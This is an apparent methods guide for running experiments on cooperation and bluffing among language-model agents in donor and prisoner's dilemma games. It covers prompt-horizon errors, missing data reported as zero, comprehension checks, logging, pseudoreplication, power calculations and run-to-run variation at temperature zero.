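Every prisoner's dilemma game in the first release lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt showed only the current round number. Backward induction, which predicts defection from the start, therefore did not apply, and the high cooperation rates did not contradict the theory. The first release wrongly described the games as lasting a random number of rounds, with a maximum of 15 that the players knew, and so compared the models' play with backward induction.

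The same mistake in a donor game would be to judge Vallinder and Hughes's agents as if they had read "round 12 of 12", when their prompts gave only the current round number. Researchers who reanalyse an experiment should take the horizon from the saved prompts, since the paper's description may be wrong.

### Missing data reported as zero

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also wrote three versions of the bluffing game: a story, a description in formal academic language, and a bare list of payoffs. In the first release, neither of the two models tested bluffed in the formal or bare versions, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun concluded that rewording had eliminated bluffing.

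The logs for those two versions lacked the field that the analysis program read, so it found no moves and reported a bluffing rate of zero. The corrected rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 are 59 per cent with the story, 59 with the formal version and 58 with the bare one. GPT-4o Mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time with the story, 67 with the formal version and 65 with the bare one. Rewording the story made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5's rate but raised GPT-4o Mini's about eightfold. The cause is unclear, because the story was also the only version that used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one.

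In a donor game, a reworded prompt might lead the program to save gifts under a new label. The average gift would then be zero, as if the new wording had stopped the models from cooperating. Experimenters can catch this error by printing the number of decisions next to every average. With six donors in each of 12 rounds, the number should be 72. An average over no decisions should be reported as missing.

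Pechon-Elkins and Chun could find these errors because they had kept every raw reply. They have published the transcripts, with a marker for each move showing whether the recorded move matches the reply.

### The game and the quantity to estimate

Suppose an experimenter wants to know which of two models, A or B, gives more to strangers. The experimenter runs populations of 12 copies of A and populations of 12 copies of B for 12 rounds each, then estimates the difference between A and B in the average share that donors give.

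In each round, every donor receives 10 new units and gives away any part of them. The recipient gets twice the gift. Both players save what they end up with and cannot give it away in later rounds. Players earn an average of 5 units per round if nobody gives and 10 if everyone gives everything, and each extra percentage point of giving adds the same amount. Earnings therefore do not compound as they did in Vallinder and Hughes's game.

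The prompt tells players that the game has at least 12 rounds, and that after round 12 and each later round there is a 75 per cent chance of another. Games last 15 rounds on average, and the chance of continuing never drops below c/b, which is 50 per cent here. Only the first 12 rounds count towards the main result, so all runs contribute equally.

The program must end games with the stated probability. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, every condition reused the same ten random numbers to decide whether a catastrophe struck, and all ten were below 0.47. As a result, every group that missed its target at a risk of 50 per cent or more lost everything. Groups of identical models suffered 96 catastrophes, compared with an expected 69. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting expected payoffs. In the donor game, the experimenter can draw a separate ending for each run and use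 the same list of endings for A and B.

The pairings should rule out direct reciprocity. Two sets of six agents take turns as donors, and each agent meets the six agents in the other set in a fixed rotation. Each pair meets every sixth round, always with the same agent as donor. Each agent therefore gives to three others and receives from a different three, so no agent can repay its own donor. Donors see the last three gifts the recipient made.

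### Questions about the rules

Before interpreting a low donation as selfish, the experimenter should check that the model understands the game. Huynh and colleagues asked one player ten questions at three points in each of 150 games, using separate calls so that the answers could not affect play.

The five models answered eight questions about facts printed in the prompt, such as the size of the target, and all 3,600 answers were correct. A question about which of two strategies earns more on average was harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 always got it right, but Grok 4.20 was right 46 per cent of the time and Qwen3-235B 33 per cent. Qwen gave the same answer at every level of risk. Questions that only require copying a number are therefore a poor test of understanding.

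The wording of a question also needs testing. Another question asked how much cash a player who contributed nothing would end up with on average. The intended answer covered the whole game, but Claude often answered only for the rest of the game, starting from the money it still had.

For the donor game, suitable questions would be:

- If you give 4 of your 10 units, how many do you keep and how many does the recipient get? (6 and 8)
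- Which gift leaves you with the most units in this round alone? (0)
- How much does each player earn per round, on average, if everyone always gives everything, and if nobody gives? (10 and 5)

A model that fails the last question may give little because it does not account for the group's gain from giving. The experimenter should report the answers and keep the model in the comparison, since its users would get the same behaviour.

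### A log of every reply

Huynh and colleagues' procedure for reading replies is worth copying. Models had up to 3,000 tokens for each reply, and a reply that hit this limit triggered a new request with a limit of up to 8,000. If the program could not find a permitted amount, it asked up to three more times. In the end, all 187,000 decisions were readable, and only two lacked the line in which the model was supposed to state its move.

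If a donor's reply is still unreadable after the retries, the program should stop the run and record it as failed. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, instead calculates how models behave from valid moves only and reports the rate of invalid moves separately. That works for single decisions, but in a donor game the other agents would already have reacted to whatever the program put in place of the missing gift.

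Failed runs can bias the comparison too, because a model may run out of tokens mostly in situations that call for long reasoning. The experimenter should decide in advance how many failures would invalidate the comparison, and publish the number for each model.

The log should also contain the exact model version, the temperature, the token limit and whether thinking was on. "Claude Haiku 4.5" is less precise than Huynh and colleagues' identifier, "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001". Companies also withdraw models, including two of the seven in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark. Alternating runs of A and B over the same days prevents a change in the service from affecting only one of them.

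### Scripted partners and several wordings

To find out why a model gives, the experimenter adds a second set of runs with one copy of the model among 11 scripted agents, using a different script in each run:

| What the scripted agents do | Gift that earns the model most |
|---|---|
| Always give nothing | Nothing |
| Always give everything | Nothing |
| Give the share that the recipient last gave | Everything |

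With the third script, each unit the model gives earns it two units when it next receives, or 1.5 on average if the next round has only a 75 per cent chance of happening. The model needs time to learn how its partners behave, so its gifts in rounds 7 to 12 are the most informative. A model that gives half in all three groups is generous however its partners behave, while one that gives a lot only in the third group is responding to incentives.

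The experimenter should also write four wordings of the prompt in advance and use all of them with both models, because small changes in wording can reverse a ranking. To check for such effects, Ye and colleagues propose an audit card on which researchers state their claim, list the changes under which it should hold, and label the result "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on changes that ought not to matter.

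An experiment with several generations would also need a neutral condition.

### One run, one observation

Agents in a run react to one another, so their donations are not independent. If one agent happens to start generous, others may give more for the rest of the game. Treating such data as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each independent run to one number and calculating all statistics from those numbers.

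Treating every donation as independent can give a much smaller standard error than using run averages. The first generations of Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude runs contain 720 donations in total. If single donations had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, treating all 720 as independent would give their average a standard error of 0.6 points. The five run averages, which were 44, 47, 50, 53 and 54 per cent, give a standard error of 1.9 points, about three times as large.

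### How many runs the comparison needs

The five averages also give a first idea of how many runs are needed. Their mean is 49.6 and their standard deviation s is about 4.2 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each model needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·s²/d² ≈ 16·s²/d²

runs. For d = 5 this comes to 11 runs per model, or 12 after a small correction for having to estimate s from the data.

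Comparing later generations takes more runs, because runs that start out alike can end far apart. If three of five runs end at 80 per cent and two at 45 per cent, for example, the standard deviation is 19 percentage points. The table shows the approximate number of runs per model, without the small correction.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
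|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 points (first-generation Claude) | 31 | 11 | 3 |
| 8.4 points (twice as much) | 123 | 44 | 11 |
| 19 points (three runs at 80%, two at 45%) | 653 | 235 | 59 |

When the formula gives a very small number of runs, that number is too low. With three runs per model, all three runs of one model would score higher than all three of the other one time in ten, even if the models did not differ.

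When runs split into successes and failures, comparing success rates is more natural. Distinguishing a model that succeeds in 60 per cent of runs from one that succeeds in 90 per cent takes about 32 runs per model. With five runs per model, a difference that large would usually go undetected. Five runs per model is still common. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates cooperation among agents that need energy to survive, uses five and acknowledges large variation between runs.

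The figure of 11 runs is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between 2.5 and 12 points, which would require between 4 and 91 runs. The five runs also come from a 2024 model in a game with compounding balances. The experimenter should therefore first do perhaps ten trial runs with each model, recalculate n and leave the trial runs out of the final comparison.

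Too many runs can mislead as well. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) notes that simulations can produce too many repetitions for the usual statistical tests to be useful. With 1,000 runs per model and s = 4.2, a difference of half a percentage point would probably be significant, though no user would notice it. The experimenter should decide before starting how large a difference must be to matter, and report the estimated difference with its margin of error.

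The main experiment has 12 runs for each of the two models under each of the four wordings, for a total of 96 runs and about 8,640 donations. It would cost about $60 at the rate per donation that Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why temperature zero does not make runs repeatable

In Huynh and colleagues' data from October 2026, repeated games often differed even at temperature 0, which some researchers use in the hope that anyone who repeats a run will get the same result. They counted two games as identical only if each of the six players made the same ten moves in both. Sets of ten games with the same model, prompt and risk contained 5.5 different games on average at temperature 0, compared with 6.6 at 0.7. The service also accepted a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, but did not guarantee that the same seed would produce the same text.

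The prompt's wording affected the number of different games more than temperature did. At a temperature of 0.7, the average number of different games per set ranged from 4.6 to 8.2 depending on the prompt, and repeating the original prompt with some added questions gave 6.1. The players could choose only 0, 2 or 4 units, which makes identical games fairly likely. Exact repeats should be rarer in a donor game where agents can give any amount.

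A repeated run is therefore a new sample, but the experimenter can fix the pairings, endings and wordings. Publishing these with all the raw replies lets others recalculate the results and look for errors like those in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first release.

### Reading the result

Suppose that under the first wording A gives 52 per cent on average and B gives 46, over 12 runs each, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points for both models. The standard error of the difference is 4.2·√(2/12), or 1.7 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. If A leads by a similar margin under the other three wordings, the experimenter can conclude that A gives more than B in this game. If A leads by 6 points under two wordings and B leads by 4 under the other two, A's average lead of 1 point does not match the result under any wording, and the experimenter should report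 that the ranking depends on the prompt.
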